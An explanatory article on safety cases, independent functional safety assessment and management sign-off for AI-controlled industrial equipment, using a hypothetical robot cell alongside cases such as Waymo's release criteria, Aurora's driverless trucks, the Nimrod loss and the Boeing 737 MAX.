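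An AI system ran a petrochemical unit at a refinery in Kawasaki for two consecutive days, according to Preferred Networks' *ENEOS and PFN Succeed in Autonomous Operation of Petrochemical Plant* (2021). By January 2024, the refinery was using AI continuously on a crude oil unit, where the AI monitored 24 main operating factors and adjusted 13 valves at once, according to Indian Chemical News' *Eneos and PFN commences world’s first AI-based autonomous operation* (2024).

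These trials show that AI can run complicated equipment for long periods, but they provide less evidence about rare dangers. Thirty-five days is 840 hours, and even a run of that length with no failures would support a claim of no better than one failure in 280 hours. The companies' announcements also focus on how long and how well the AI ran. To judge its safety, an engineer would need to know how often the plant came close to its limits, how often operators stepped in, and whether the conventional trips ever acted.

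## The safety case and its independent assessment

Before the robot cell starts, its engineers may have results from 10,000 test pictures, ten timed stops and a month of shadow operation. None of these results alone shows that the cell is safe, so engineers combine them in a safety case, and an independent assessor judges whether it is sound. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023) quotes UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products such as driverless cars. The standard defines a safety case as "a structured argument, supported by a body of ..." that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment.

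Under UL 4600, a risk is acceptable if it fits the overall risk "as determined in the safety case", so developers must state how much risk they accept and defend the figure. ISO/PAS 8800 and TR 5469 require a similar argument, according to Locherer and colleagues, but the EU's Machinery Regulation and AI Act do not mention one.

### From a test result to a claim

Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, traces the form of these arguments to the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, who separated the parts of an argument in the 1950s. In the shadow test of the detector, the data are 1,200 entries without a missed person. The claim is that the detector misses a person in fewer than one entry in 400, and the qualifier is that the engineers are 95 per cent confident of this. The warrant, which explains why the data support the claim, is that the month's entries were independent and typical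 of future ones. Shift records might back this up by showing that the month included night work and jammed pallets. A rebuttal is a circumstance in which the claim would be false, such as workers starting to wear grey overalls that the detector has never seen.

Anyone can check the arithmetic behind the one in 400. Checking the warrant takes someone who knows how the plant runs.

### A safety case for the robot cell

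Hawkins starts from an established method by Tim Kelly, a safety researcher at York. Engineers state a claim, define its terms, choose a way to support it and split it into smaller claims until evidence can support each one directly. They often draw the result as a tree in Goal Structuring Notation, a standard set of boxes and arrows.

The top claim for the robot cell might be "the cell is acceptably safe for stacking castings in normal production". "The cell" means one set of drawings and one version of the model. "Normal production" includes cleaning and clearing jams, because workers do both while the cell is in use. "Acceptably safe" means that each hazard on the engineers' list meets its target. The engineers list three hazards: the arm crushes someone, a casting falls from the gripper, or the conveyor traps a hand. The table covers the first hazard and assumes that the detector alone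 protects the opening.

| Claim | Evidence | Assumption | Doubt that could defeat the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| The detector misses no more than one entry in 1.7 million | Picture tests, films of people entering, shadow operation | Future entries resemble the tested ones | The model missed a quarter of crouching people |
| The arm stops before a detected person reaches it | Ten timed stops with the heaviest casting; a timer that stops the arm if the detector is late | People walk at up to 1.6 metres a second | The brakes wear, or somebody runs |
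| A fault in the camera, computer or network stops the arm | Tests with deliberate faults | The tests include every important fault | An attacker replays old footage of an empty opening |
| The arm stays still until someone resets it | Tests of every path through the control program | The person at the reset button can see the whole cell | A worker is crouching behind a pallet |

Some doubts contradict a claim. A film of the arm moving towards an undetected worker shows that the first claim is false for that worker. Other doubts only weaken the link between the evidence and the claim. If the same ten workers appear in all the films, the detector may still be good enough, but the films don't show that it is.

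Hawkins gives engineers five ways to respond to a doubt. They can rebut it with evidence, as when the flashing lamp in the camera's view exposes replayed footage. They can change the system, for example by moving the reset button to where the whole cell is visible. If the doubt concerns the quality of the evidence, they can add a separate argument for trusting it, such as a check of how people labelled the pictures. If the doubt concerns daily work, they can add an argument about operation, such as a schedule for inspecting the brakes. Finally, they can monitor for signs that the claim has become false, by recording every stop that takes longer than expected.

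Hawkins keeps the arguments about evidence and operation separate from the main argument about risk. Combining them makes the document long, and readers lose track of what prevents the accident. Some operational evidence, such as inspection records, cannot exist before start-up, so until then the safety case can only contain the plan for collecting it.

The tests fall far short of supporting the first claim, so only a change to the system can resolve the doubt about the detector. The engineers could add the laser scanner and use the detector only to slow the arm. The first claim would then be that the scanner stops the arm for anyone who enters, which ordinary SIL 2 evidence can support. A new claim would state that the detector cannot delay or override the scanner.

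If the engineers write the safety case after the cell is built, they will be under pressure to defend their existing design. Hawkins therefore asks developers to stop at each level of the argument and look for serious doubts before going on. His worked example is an insulin pump, with low blood sugar, high blood sugar and infection as the initial hazards. The search for doubts adds a fourth, an allergic reaction to the pump's materials, which was already known from earlier pumps. The example is simplified, and Hawkins says independent developers still need to try the method on more complex systems.

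### Waymo's twelve release criteria

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, has published the fullest list of what a company checks before releasing an AI system. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) describes twelve criteria that Waymo applies to each new release and that form the branches of its safety case. Some criteria measure how the car is expected to drive, while others check whether staff have finished the safety work and done it rigorously.

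| Type | Criterion | How Waymo judges it |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | Collision avoidance testing | Compares the car with a reference driver in conflicts that other road users start; each group of scenarios has a minimum score |
| Performance | Predicted collision risk | Compares predicted collisions per million miles, by severity, with an adjusted human benchmark |
| Performance | Impeded progress | Compares improper stops, slowing and stranded cars with target rates |
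| Performance | Rules of the road | Sets minimum scores for groups of scenarios, compares compliance with targets, and reviews a sample of events |
| Performance | Vulnerable road users | Reviews notable events with pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists, drawn from all the criteria |
| Performance | High severity assessment | Checks coverage of foreseeable situations that could cause serious injury, how often new ones appear, and how the car performs in them |
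| Process | System safety | Checks that staff have completed the hazard analyses and met the resulting requirements |
| Process | Cybersecurity | Weighs how feasible an attack is against the harm it could do, and follows up serious weaknesses |
| Process | Verification and validation | Checks that each requirement has passed its tests, and assesses the risk of any that have not |
| Process | Conservative severity estimates | Rates each software bug by its worst plausible outcome and checks that staff have dealt with it |
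| Process | Risk management | Reviews each risk that remains above "very low" and checks that staff resolve it on time |
| Process | Field safety | Monitors cars in service for new risks, and reviews how well the monitoring works |

Favarò and colleagues name system safety, verification and validation, risk management and field safety as examples of process criteria. Cybersecurity and the severity estimates are best classed as process criteria too, because both depend mainly on how staff handle known weaknesses.

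The reference driver in the collision tests is a computer model of a person who is sober and always watching the conflict. This is a demanding comparison, since many human drivers do not meet that standard. The predicted collision rate combines real collisions and near misses with simulations of what might have happened, so it depends partly on the quality of the simulator.

The paper contains no numerical targets. Favarò and colleagues argue that industry and regulators should first agree on what to measure, and they refer readers to other Waymo papers for how the company sets some of its targets. Outsiders can therefore see what Waymo examines but can't tell from the list whether a particular release should have passed.

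Waymo decides whether to deploy by making a qualitative judgement of all twelve results together, because it knows of no way to combine such different risks into one number. A single missed target rarely determines the decision, although single events have blocked or restricted deployments in the past.

A factory could use much of the list. False stops in the robot cell are the equivalent of impeded progress, and the separate review for vulnerable road users could become one for crouching workers, drawing on every test. But the factory should keep a fixed limit on missed people. Without one, a detector with very few false stops could look good enough overall even though it fails to detect some workers.

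### The five stages of assessment

An assessor who arrives the week before start-up can reject a poor safety case but can do little to improve the machine. IEC 61511, the standard for process plants, therefore suggests assessing functional safety in five stages, which the 61508 Association describes. The findings in the table are invented.

| Stage | When it takes place | What an assessor might find in the robot cell |
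|---|---|---|
| 1 | After the hazard analysis and the safety requirements specification | The specification leaves out people who crawl under pallets |
| 2 | After the design | Workers in the test pictures also appear in the training pictures |
| 3 | After installation and validation, with operating and maintenance procedures written | The timed stops used an older version of the model |
| 4 | After some experience of operation | People enter 80 times a day instead of 40 |
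| 5 | After a change, and before the plant retires the system | Nobody repeated the tests after the camera was moved |

The standard lets plants arrange the stages differently, as long as an assessment takes place before the hazard is present. Many owners conclude that stage 3 alone is enough. The Association points out that this saves no work, because the assessor still has to cover everything in the earlier stages, and the findings come too late to prevent expensive changes. If the assessor finds the shared workers at stage 2, the developer can collect new test pictures while the builder finishes the cell, whereas the same finding at stage 3 delays production.

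Before the hazard is present, the assessment must confirm that:

- the hazard and risk assessment is complete and correct
- the project team has carried out or resolved its recommendations
- procedures for design changes exist and the team has followed them
- the team has resolved the recommendations of earlier assessments
- the design, construction and installation match the safety requirements specification, and the team has resolved any differences
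- safety, operating, maintenance and emergency procedures are in place
- the validation plan is suitable and validation is complete
- employees have had their training, and operating and maintenance staff have the information they need
- plans exist for further assessments.

The detector-only version of the robot cell would fail on validation because the specification requires SIL 2 and no test has shown that this version meets it, however well the team has done everything else. The version with the scanner could pass, provided the workers know that the scanner, not the camera, protects them. The assessor concludes by recommending acceptance, qualified acceptance or rejection.

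An assessment goes further than an audit, which only checks whether people have suitable procedures and follow them. An auditor could confirm that two people labelled each picture, as the procedure requires, but an assessor should also ask whether both missed hands sticking out from behind pallets. The Association finds that the most serious faults tend to be in areas the project has not addressed at all, so it wants the lead assessor to be capable of more than "ticking boxes".

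The simpler machine standards, IEC 62061 and ISO 13849, do not explicitly require a functional safety assessment. A robot cell built to either standard might therefore never undergo one, but its managers would still have to show that they had checked the risks in an equivalent way. For a cell that depends on a trained model, the five stages are sensible even where they are optional.

### How independent the assessor must be

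IEC 61508 requires more independence as the safety integrity level rises. Yokogawa, which sells assessments, explains the levels in the 2010 edition:

| SIL | Minimum | Preferred |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Independent person | |
| 2 | Independent person | Independent department |
| 3 | Independent department | Independent organisation |
| 4 | Independent organisation | |

*Programmable Electronic Mining Systems* (Sammarco and Fries, 2003), a guide from an American government institute, defines an independent person as someone who has no part in the work under assessment and no direct responsibility for it. An independent department is likewise separate from the departments that do the work. According to an IEC explanation reproduced in Omron's *Is There Any Correlation Between The Level Of Independence Required*, a large company can use its own specialists as an independent organisation if they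 have separate management and resources. A small company may have to hire outsiders even where the standard requires only an independent person.

For the robot cell at SIL 2, an engineer from another project could do the assessment, though the standard prefers a separate department. If a new hazard analysis raised the requirement to SIL 3, that engineer would no longer be independent enough. In *A Closer Look at Clause 8 of IEC 61508-1* (2026), published by the testing company Intertek, James Lynskey reports that many of the engineers he trains for the company misunderstand this point. He describes companies that discover late in a project that their assessors belong to the team they should be judging. Intertek sells independent assessments, so it has a commercial interest in giving this warning, but the table supports it.

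These minimum levels depend on the SIL, not on how new the technology is. A trained detector at SIL 2 has the same minimum as a light curtain at SIL 2, although far fewer people have experience assessing trained detectors. A factory using one for the first time has good reason to choose the stricter option.

### The dispute over confirmation bias

In September 2006, a British military aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had leaked onto a hot pipe. A safety case completed about a year earlier had concluded that the aircraft was safe.

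Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the inquiry and later became a judge, described what went wrong in a speech to nuclear engineers, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017). He said the manufacturer took four years to write the safety case and charged several hundred thousand pounds. Nobody at the aircraft's home base was involved, and few there knew the safety case existed. Forty per cent of the risks had not been properly closed off, including the one that destroyed the aircraft. The safety case did not deal with the lack of fire suppression in a compartment where fuel lines ran close to pipes at 400 degrees.

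Haddon-Cave found that people writing military safety cases generally set out to argue that equipment was safe instead of asking what might make it unsafe. Nancy Leveson, a safety researcher at MIT, makes a similar objection. As Hawkins summarises it, people who start from the conclusion that a system is safe look for evidence that supports it and tend to ignore the rest. In the robot cell, an engineer who has to show that the detector works may report the 99 per cent detection rate and leave the results for crouching workers in an appendix.

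In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, Leveson (2011) also questioned the overall record of safety cases, writing that some industries that use them, such as offshore oil, have had "much higher accident rates". *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* calls this a bold statement. The comparison is weak evidence against safety cases because offshore drilling is dangerous however companies document it. Safety cases also spread in response to disasters, including the Piper Alpha oil platform fire of 1988, so a bad accident record may be why an industry adopted them.

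There is also little empirical evidence that safety cases help, as Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2021) concede in *Safety Cases*. They support the use of safety cases but regard the criticism about bias as credible. The Nimrod inquiry concluded that a careful safety case would have prevented the loss of the aircraft. This judgement concerns only one accident, but it is plausible, because anyone who studied the compartment carefully should have noticed fuel lines beside hot pipes.

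Defenders of safety cases have three main remedies. One is to have someone other than the testers write the safety case. At Waymo, the writers are certified safety experts who did not develop or run the company's test methods. The owners of those methods check that the safety case describes them correctly, and another independent reviewer inside the company looks for bias, according to Favarò and colleagues.

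But an outside writer can lack knowledge of how the system is used. The Nimrod safety case was written far from the people who flew and maintained the aircraft, and Haddon-Cave wanted future cases to be "home-grown", with a major role for operators and maintainers. To meet both concerns in the robot cell, an engineer from outside the detector team could write the safety case, and the workers who free jammed pallets could explain where they stand, when they crouch and what they do when the arm stops too often.

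A second remedy is to search deliberately for defeaters, which are doubts that would make a claim or its support fail. Hawkins asks the developers themselves to do this throughout the work. It takes little effort, and it makes people who know the system well responsible for asking what could go wrong. Developers may still choose doubts they can easily answer, so Hawkins would record each doubt and its answer to let a reviewer see whether the hard ones are missing. Too many trivial doubts would make the argument hard to follow, which was another problem with the Nimrod safety case. Haddon-Cave warned of "a false comfort in complexity" after seeing argument diagrams that were yards long.

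The last remedy is outside review. Reviewers may know of accidents elsewhere and notice assumptions that the authors never wrote down. Yet the Nimrod safety case had outside review, with the defence company QinetiQ as independent adviser, according to the extract in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review*. An expert at the earlier inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash said that safety auditors tended to follow paper trails and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate. A reviewer of the robot cell should therefore read the file and also stand at the opening during a jam.

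Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases, which he called "invaluable" when people use them properly. He recommended renaming them "risk cases" and making them shorter and in plain language. *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), which the British safety consultancy Adelard wrote for the UK's nuclear regulator, lists generating safety cases among the possible uses of language models. This would make it easy to produce the kind of long, fluent document that Haddon-Cave criticised, so someone who knows the plant would have to check each claim.

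### Whether assessors can judge a trained model

An independent assessor needs relevant knowledge to be of much use. The IET's *Competency Framework for Independent Safety Assessors* includes knowledge of the domain, system or technology alongside safety principles, auditing skills and the ability to stay independent. The 61508 Association warns that people working outside their experience often don't realise what they don't know.

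An assessor with 20 years' experience of relays and valves will probably examine the robot cell's brakes very well, but may accept a calculation that multiplies the miss rates of successive frames, because multiplying rates is normal for independent hardware faults. They may also not think to check whether the same workers appear in the training and test pictures. A machine learning specialist would probably notice both problems but might overlook a reset button placed where the view of the cell is poor.

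Recent publications suggest that ordinary assessment methods may not be enough. Adelard finds that the lack of a full specification makes hazard analysis of AI systems difficult and limits what tests can show. It advises analysing the whole system, including its operators and other protection, before the AI. This suits assessors with a conventional background, since they can judge the laser scanner and the brakes, but it helps much less if the AI detector is the only protection. In 2023 the UK nuclear regulator supported a trial in which Adelard wrote example safety cases for AI systems to find the parts that were hard to justify.

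An assessor may check an ordinary safety sensor by testing whether it detects a black cylinder of a set size. Locherer and colleagues, two of whom work for a sensor manufacturer, warn that a developer could train a model to recognise every published test object, and the model might still miss a person in dark overalls. They suggest that certification bodies build realistic test sets and keep them secret, or follow projects closely during development. Both would take skilled staff and money, and Locherer and colleagues expect smaller companies to struggle with the cost of the tools and procedures.

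They also question whether the bodies that certify safety components have the capacity to assess AI, and say there is no systematic assessment method that these bodies accept. Their doubts, Adelard's analysis and Lynskey's experience from training courses are good reason for concern. But none of the three measured how often assessors miss faults in trained models, so the size of the skills gap is unknown.

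A factory can reduce the risk by appointing a functional safety assessor and a machine learning specialist to examine the links between their subjects together. It can also test them beforehand. The engineers could write a practice safety case for an imaginary detector and plant several errors in it, such as a worker who appears in both the training and test pictures, a miss rate averaged over all postures, and a stopping-time test run on the wrong model version. Assessors who find none of these errors are not ready to judge the real detector.

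## Who signs off inside the company

An assessor can recommend starting the robot cell, but someone with authority over the factory has to accept the remaining risk and allow the arm to run. Companies call this decision sign-off, but they also use the word for three other acts, and people easily mistake a signature on one for a signature on another.

### Four acts with one name

| Act | Who performs it | What the signature means for the robot cell | What follows if it is wrong |
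|---|---|---|---|
| Attesting to work | The engineer who did or checked it | The arm stopped in time in ten timed tests with the heaviest casting | The employer usually pays for an honest mistake; an engineer who knowingly signs a false record may face dismissal or prosecution |
| Recommending | The independent assessor | The evidence supports acceptance, acceptance with conditions, or rejection | A client may sue over a careless assessment, but the owner keeps its own duties |
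| Declaring conformity | The manufacturer, through someone authorised to sign for it | The cell meets the product law that applies to it | Authorities can act against the manufacturer, and injured people can claim compensation |
| Accepting the risk and authorising start-up | The owner, through a manager with enough authority | The factory knows what could still go wrong and will run the cell anyway | The owner answers for harm to its workers, in some countries under criminal law |

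An engineer's attestation covers one piece of work and should identify it exactly. A note that reads "detector tested, OK" would look just as valid after someone had replaced the model.

Under the EU's Machinery Regulation, the manufacturer takes responsibility for a machine's compliance by drawing up the declaration of conformity. For a robot cell, the manufacturer is normally the integrator. The model's developer may also be liable, because the EU's new Product Liability Directive counts software as a product. For products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, a worker injured because of a defective detection model could claim against the firm that trained it.

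The owner can hire outsiders for almost every task in the project, but it can't hand over its duty to protect people. The 61508 Association says that IEC 61511 requires the asset owner or end user to ensure that functional safety assessments take place, although the whole supply chain must comply with the clauses on assessment. The Association adds that most developed countries have severe penalties for owners who neglect their duty of care. A favourable assessment helps the owner show that it made a reasonable effort. A recommendation to reject weakens that case if the owner starts the cell anyway, because its own files then contain written proof that it knew about the problem.

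The person who signs for the owner also needs the power to refuse. A shift supervisor who cannot delay production or pay for a laser scanner has no real choice but to sign.

### The pre-startup review in process plants

American plants that hold large amounts of dangerous chemicals must carry out a pre-startup safety review. The requirement is in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals*, which covers listed toxic and reactive chemicals and, with some exceptions, processes with at least 10,000 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes) of flammable gas or liquid. Before the chemicals enter the process, the review must confirm that:

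- the construction and equipment match the design specifications
- adequate safety, operating, maintenance and emergency procedures are in place
- a new plant has had a hazard analysis, and staff have resolved or carried out its recommendations
- a modified plant has followed its procedure for managing changes
- everyone who operates the process has completed their training.

The change management procedure must cover the technical reasons for a change, its effect on safety and health, the new operating instructions, how long the change will last and who must authorise it.

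An AI program can go live without the review. An existing plant needs one only if a change is significant enough to alter its process safety information, the written file of chemical data, safe limits, instrument diagrams and safety systems. Suppose a plant wants an AI program to set a reactor's temperature. If the plant raises the safe upper limit from 180 to 185 degrees to give the program more room, the file changes and the plant must hold a review. If the program only sends settings to the existing controller and stays below 180, the engineers may find nothing in the file to change. The program would then go through the procedure for managing changes but not the review. The owner would be wise to hold one anyway, because a program that keeps the reactor at 179 degrees all day leaves less margin than operators who kept it near 170.

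The rule is also vague about who decides. A plant must record the name of the person who inspects a relief valve and the identity of every employee it trains. But the review is assigned only to "the employer", and the paragraph on it doesn't require any particular person to sign. Each plant has to settle this in its own procedures. Otherwise, it may have a completed checklist but no way to identify who accepted the risk.

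The rule also does not require anyone who understands machine learning. The hazard analysis team must include an employee with experience of the process and someone who knows the method of analysis. In California, *Section 7863* of the Labor Code also requires the review itself to include "knowledgeable operating employees". These operators might know that the night shift switches the AI program to manual whenever the reactor foams, which no drawing would show.

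A plant that follows IEC 61511 also needs the functional safety assessment, which, like the review, covers procedures and training. Planning for the assessment has to consider the assessors' responsibilities and authority, and the 61508 Association wants all parties to approve the plan beforehand. The plan is a good place to state whether the assessors can delay the start or only advise against it.

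### Risk acceptance by rank in US defence

The US armed forces specify more clearly who signs. Their system safety standard is MIL-STD-882, currently in edition 882E with Change 1, the U.S. Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023). A revision is in preparation. According to slides from a 2024 conference of NDIA, an American defence industry association, a working group had found 62 gaps in the standard, and the Air Force would prepare an 882F if the group recommended it.

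Engineers rate each hazard by the severity and probability of the possible accident, and a matrix turns the two ratings into a high, serious, medium or low risk. A hazard that could kill someone never counts as low risk, however improbable the death, unless the engineers eliminate the hazard. The risk level determines who may accept the risk. The Department of Defense (2020) sets the ranks for new equipment. The U.S. Air Force's *The Department of the Air Force Mishap Prevention Program* (2026) contains a local version for the Arnold Engineering Development Complex, a large test site.

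| Risk level in the standard | Who accepts it for new equipment | Who accepts it at Arnold | How often Arnold reviews it |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | The acquisition executive, the service's most senior buying official | The commander of the complex | Every year |
| Serious | An executive who oversees a group of programmes | A group or division head | Every two years |
| Medium or low | The programme manager | A squadron head | Every three years |

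The right person must accept the risk before anyone is exposed to it. For serious and high risks, a representative of the future users must also formally agree beforehand, so the people who want the equipment finished cannot accept such risks alone. According to AcqNotes' *Element 7 “Accept risk and document”*, a summary of the 2012 text, the project then records each decision in a hazard tracking system, and the government keeps the supporting documents for the life of the equipment. If accident reports later show that the risk is higher than people thought, someone has to accept it again at the new level. According to an NDIA (2015) presentation, if a new high risk comes to light in aircraft already in service, the whole fleet stays on the ground until the acquisition executive accepts the risk.

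The standard also covers missing evidence about software. According to NDIA slides from 2012, engineers consider how much control the software has over a hazard, from fully autonomous downwards, and how severe the hazard is to decide how thoroughly they must analyse and test the software. If they leave any of that work undone, the gap receives a risk level. For autonomous software that could kill someone, the level is high, so project staff who skip the tests must explain the omission to the most senior official in the table.

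The project team usually writes the estimate that decides who signs. This is the weak point, because a programme manager who wants to avoid asking a superior has a reason to call an accident "remote" instead of "occasional". Arnold's rules limit this. Signs, training and protective clothing cannot by themselves justify a major reduction in risk. A protection that depends on human action can lower the probability only to the middle of the scale, because people make between 1 and 100 errors in every 1,000 safety-critical actions. Anyone who claims that a measure reduces the severity by more than one level must explain why.

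Arnold calls a risk "medium" when the standard calls it serious, and "low" when the standard calls it medium. A commander who sees only Arnold's label could underestimate the hazard. For software, however, Arnold treats a serious risk as high.

A factory could adopt the same principle. If the detector alone protected the opening of the robot cell, a death during the cell's life would be likely enough to make the risk high, and the decision would go to the company's chief executive. If the laser scanner were also in place and tested, the plant manager could sign. Project staff would have a good reason to add the scanner, because they would not have to persuade the chief executive to approve the system.

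### Waymo's three tiers

Waymo goes through its approval process before it releases safety-relevant software updates, moves into new areas or introduces new vehicles, according to its *Safe to Deploy*. Favarò and colleagues describe three tiers of staff who take part.

Each of the company's twelve release criteria depends on a method with a formal owner, such as the specialist in charge of collision avoidance testing. The owners propose the targets, run the evaluation, write a report on each release and present it in person. A steering committee of senior technical and managerial staff reviews the proposed targets and later turns the twelve reports into one recommendation. The Safety Board approves the targets, with or without changes, and makes the final decision on the release.

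The timing of the targets matters as much as the tiers. Waymo sets or reconfirms its targets before each evaluation begins. Suppose a factory's managers agree that the robot cell's detector may cause up to 20 false stops a day, and the trial then produces 27. If they still want to accept it, they have to admit that it missed the target and explain their decision. If they had waited for the result before setting a limit, they might have settled on 30 and recorded a pass. They could be tempted to set the limit for missed people the same way, which would be far more dangerous.

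The Board can still approve a release that misses a target, and it can limit what it approves. It can leave out newer conditions, such as denser fog, cap the number of miles the fleet may drive, divide those miles among cities according to how well the company understands each one, and introduce the release gradually. These options are valuable because a board that can only approve or reject may feel pressed to approve a product that is nearly ready. They also make it easier to approve something with a known weakness, so each limit needs a reason in the record.

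Separate reviews check whether Waymo's operations and incident teams are ready to support the release. New evaluation methods usually begin as background information and become formal criteria only after staff from several departments agree.

Favarò and colleagues do not say who sits on the Board, how it votes or whether any member has a veto. Everyone in the three tiers works for Waymo, including product and operations staff as well as safety and legal staff. The structure makes it clear who is accountable, but outsiders have to trust that the Board would turn down a release the business badly wanted.

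### Aurora and the truck maker

Aurora, which develops driverless trucks, had a public disagreement of this kind with a supplier. It began commercial driverless trips between Dallas and Houston in spring 2025, with an observer riding in the back of the cab on some of them. Axios' *Aurora's driverless trucks have a human observer behind the wheel again* (2025) reported that Aurora moved the observer to the driver's seat less than three weeks later. Paccar, which built the trucks, had asked for a person in that seat because of "certain prototype parts" in the base vehicle, according to the statement that Heavy Duty Trucking reprinted.

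Aurora insisted in *Updating our driverless operations* that safety did not require the change. It cited a safety case with nearly 10,000 requirements and 2.7 million tests, and more than 6,000 driverless miles on the route. These figures don't address Paccar's concern, because the driving software could pass millions of tests without revealing that a prototype part might wear out early. Six thousand miles is also a short distance. Even with no serious faults, it would show only that, at 95 per cent confidence, such faults occur no more than once every 2,000 miles on average.

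It is also unclear what protection the observer provided. Aurora stated that the observer would not operate the truck and that its system would still handle every driving task, including pulling over. Yet Insurance Journal's *Driverless Trucking Firm Aurora Puts Human Back in Driver’s Seat* (2025) reported that the person would be able to intervene if needed. A safety case should specify whether the observer may take over, and count the observer as protection only if so, because someone who never touches the controls cannot compensate for a failing part. An observer who may take over needs training, a rule about when to act and enough time to do it.

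Both companies may have had good reasons, since Aurora knew more about its software and Paccar about its parts. Paccar would also have shared the blame for a crash without controlling the decision to drive. Aurora gave way and accepted a person in the seat, which kept its trucks running and preserved the partnership. In July 2026 it introduced a second generation of trucks with another manufacturer, International. *Aurora Rolls Out Next Generation of Driverless Trucks for Commercial Freight* (Lockridge, 2026) describes their hardware as cheaper and designed to last a million miles. The engineering firm Roush aims to reach a rate of 1,000 Aurora-equipped trucks a year by the end of 2026, according to FleetOwner's *Aurora launches second-generation driverless trucks to expand autonomous freight* (2026). At that scale, an unresolved dispute over a part would affect far more vehicles.

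The parties to the robot cell can avoid most of this by settling the question in the contract. If the arm's maker warns that the arm's brakes are a prototype, the factory should keep the cell off until the maker and the integrator agree on a test, a replacement or temporary protection. A supplier that knows of a hazard should be able to block the start-up, but only the owner should be able to order it. The contract also needs a deadline and an outside expert to settle disputes, or a supplier could use its right to stop the cell as leverage in an argument about money.

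Few other companies that use AI in industry have published how they decide. Another truck developer, Kodiak, had finished 93 per cent of its safety case for driverless long-haul trips and planned to start them by the end of 2026, according to Heavy Duty Trucking's *Kodiak* (2026). The percentage measures progress on the safety case but is a poor guide to the risk, because the remaining 7 per cent could contain the hardest problem. Publishing a target date also puts pressure on whoever has to sign, because people outside the company then expect the trips to start by that date.

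### The Boeing 737 MAX

Pressure of this kind helped make the signatures on the Boeing 737 MAX much less meaningful. Two 737 MAXs crashed, one off Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a program called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single faulty sensor wrongly showed it was too high. MCAS was conventional software with no machine learning, and Boeing's engineers could read every line of it.

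The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, allows some employees of aircraft makers to check and approve work on its behalf. Those at Boeing were on the company's payroll and worked among the colleagues whose designs they checked. The transportation committee of the US House of Representatives investigated the arrangement and published its report in September 2020.

In 2012, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and judged the outcome catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would react within four seconds, and the company did not give the FAA the test result. In 2013, Boeing staff noted that presenting MCAS as a new function could lead to more certification work and pilot training. They decided to describe it to outsiders as an addition to an older system, and one of the Boeing employees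 acting for the FAA agreed. Boeing later allowed MCAS to move the horizontal tail by up to 2.5 degrees at a time instead of 0.6. Some FAA officials who relied on the earlier description never learned of the change.

Boeing was under both schedule and financial pressure. It was racing to catch up with a rival Airbus model, and a clock in a project meeting room counted down to the next deadline. It had also promised Southwest Airlines a million dollars off each aircraft if the FAA required simulator training for pilots. In a 2016 internal survey, 39 per cent of the responding employees who acted for the FAA reported situations in which they felt potential undue pressure.

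People signed every required document, but some did so without important test results, some approved a description that hid what was new, and many depended on the project's managers for their pay and careers. Sign-off for the robot cell could fail in the same way. If the developer describes a new detector as "an improved version of the existing light curtain", the assessor may never ask about crouching workers.

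Boeing redesigned MCAS so that it compares two sensors, activates only once each time the nose rises too far, and never pushes harder than the pilots can pull. In 2019, Boeing made its engineers report to the chief engineer instead of to the managers of each business. A US law of December 2020 requires the FAA to approve each new company employee who will act on the FAA's behalf, and forbids companies to interfere with these employees' work. An expert panel set up under that law reported in February 2024 that Boeing's new structure was better but still made retaliation possible, especially in decisions about pay and layoffs.

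The month before, a panel that filled an unused door opening had blown out of a 737 MAX in flight, though nobody died. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air accidents, found that factory workers had opened the panel for a repair and that four bolts were missing when the aircraft left the factory. Boeing had no record that the panel had been opened, so nobody inspected it afterwards, and better rules for signatures had not prevented this.

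The FAA stopped Boeing from issuing the final airworthiness certificates for new 737 MAX aircraft in 2019. In September 2025, it let Boeing resume issuing some of them, with Boeing and FAA staff issuing certificates in alternate weeks. The accidents also show that liability can differ between a company and an individual. In 2021, Boeing agreed to pay about $2.5 billion to settle a charge that it had conspired to defraud the FAA. Prosecutors tried one of its pilots for fraud over what the FAA had learned about MCAS, and a jury acquitted him.

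### Vetoes, reporting lines and dissent

A factory that sets up its own sign-off has to decide who can refuse approval. In US defence, the users' representative must agree before anyone accepts a serious or high risk, which amounts to a veto. An assessor under IEC 61511 only makes recommendations, and California gives operators a place in the review but no power to block it. In the robot cell, the workers who free jammed pallets face the danger, so one of them could hold the users' veto.

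A safety officer who can veto deployment may do so too often, because managers will blame the officer for an accident but rarely for a month of lost production. One solution is to require anyone who uses the veto to state what evidence they would need to lift it. A more senior manager could still overrule the veto, but only in writing and under their own name.

Deciding who safety staff should report to is harder, because those who work inside the project know it well but depend on its manager. The Department of Defense uses both internal and separate safety staff. Its lead systems engineer runs the safety work and reports to the programme manager, but for the largest programmes a separate team assesses the technical risks, and an official outside the programme's chain of command must approve the assessment. The robot cell's safety engineer could likewise work with the project team every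 day while another department decides on their pay and promotion. Judging by the expert panel's findings at Boeing, changing the formal reporting line is not enough if the project can still influence those decisions.

Objections can also get lost before they reach senior leaders. When Waymo's steering committee turns twelve reports into one recommendation, it could barely mention an objection from one method's owner. That risk is lower because the owners present personally and senior leaders can question the technical experts directly. A factory can go further and attach every unresolved objection to the sign-off form in the objector's own words, with the answer and the name of whoever decided.

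The 61508 Association sees assessment as a collaboration and suggests that an assessor who meets a defensive reaction may need to be less critical and more helpful. This is good advice for getting people to hand over their records, but it could lead an assessor to soften a finding because the team took offence. If the assessor kept the first draft of each finding with the final one, the plant manager could see what changed.

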